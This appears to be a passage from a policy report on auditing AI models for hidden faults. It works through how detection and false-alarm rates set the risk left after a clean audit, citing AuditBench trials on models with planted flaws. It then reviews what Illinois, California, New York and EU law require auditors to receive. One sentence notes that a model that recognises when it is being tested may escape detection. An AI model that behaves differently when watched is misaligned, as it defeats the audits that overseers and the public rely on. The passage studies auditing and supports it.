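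The developer has an incentive to release as little data as possible if the auditor presumes compliance, and a reason to supply more if the auditor presumes noncompliance. Cen and Alur point out that the rules for New York City's hiring law call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant", but do not specify which presumption to use. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, no amount of data can produce a statistically significant result.

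The value of a clean result also depends on three quantities. One is the prior chance, p, that the model has a fault. Another is the detection rate, d, the share of faulty models that the method catches. The last is the false-alarm rate, a, the share of faultless models that it flags. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Suppose 500 of 10,000 models have a hidden fault, so the prior chance of a fault is 5%. If the audit method flags 10% of the 9,500 faultless models, it clears the other 8,550.

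If the method catches 75% of faults, it clears 125 faulty models, and a model with a clean result has a 125/8,675, or about 1.4%, chance of being faulty. If it catches only 30%, it clears 350 faulty models, and the chance is 350/8,900, or about 3.9%. The first audit removes most of the original 5% risk, while the second removes about a fifth of it. The two reports could be equally long and confidently worded, so a reviewer needs the detection rate to tell them apart.

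An alarm would be far from conclusive with either method. The better method flags 375 faulty models and 950 faultless ones, so a flagged model has a 28% chance of being faulty. With the weaker method, the chance is about 14%. An alarm is a reason to investigate further, ideally with a method that makes different mistakes.

The risk that remains after a clean result also depends on how common hidden faults are. If 20% of models had one, a model with a clean result would still have about a 6.5% chance of a hidden fault with the better method and 16% with the weaker one. Nobody knows the true share for commercial models, so a reviewer should repeat the calculation with several values.

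Detection rates have to come from trials on models with planted flaws, and in AuditBench they varied widely depending on how the researchers had trained the models. An auditor who quotes a detection rate should therefore describe the models and flaws used to measure it. If the audited model recognises when it is being tested and the trial models did not, the method may catch a smaller share of flaws than it did in the trials.

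A second audit helps only if it could catch what the first one missed. Two clean results from methods that each catch 75% of faults would lower the risk of a fault from 5% to about 0.4% if their errors were independent. If both auditors used the same prompts and tools, they would probably miss the same faults.

### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, which the laws define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. None of the laws expressly requires a developer to give an auditor a model's weights or activations. The laws impose the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

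Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they have complied with the act's requirements on managing catastrophic risk. These include publishing a safety framework and following it.

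An audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework is mainly an audit of the company's conduct. Suppose the framework promises that the company will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons. The auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and acted on the results. The company could pass even if its model had a hidden fault that the tests missed.

The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor might argue that this covers weights or activations when there is no other way to check compliance, but the act's access rules do not mention them. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, much as in the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues propose.

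Illinois requires some of the information that a reviewer needs. The auditor must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, explain any material departures from the requirements, and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and payment must not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the act does not expressly require detection rates or checks for side effects.

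California and New York require less. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* similarly require developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise risk assessments when releasing a model. The summaries must include how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could apparently meet that duty by disclosing that they were hardly involved.

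New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would add annual verification by outsiders and direct a state office to set the level of access that developers must provide. That could include access to a model's interior, although the bill does not specify weights or activations.

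The EU AI Act goes further in limited circumstances. It requires a conformity assessment before high-risk systems, such as some hiring tools, go on the market. Depending on the system and the standards available, the provider may carry out the assessment itself or need an outside organisation (a notified body). As adopted in 2024, Annex VII of the act entitles a notified body to access the trained model, including its relevant parameters, when the assessment requires it. The notified body must first exhaust other reasonable means of checking and give reasons for its request.

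For general-purpose models, Article 92 lets the European Commission request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, when it evaluates a model. These provisions give officials and notified bodies a way to look inside a model, but they do not make doing so a routine part of every audit.
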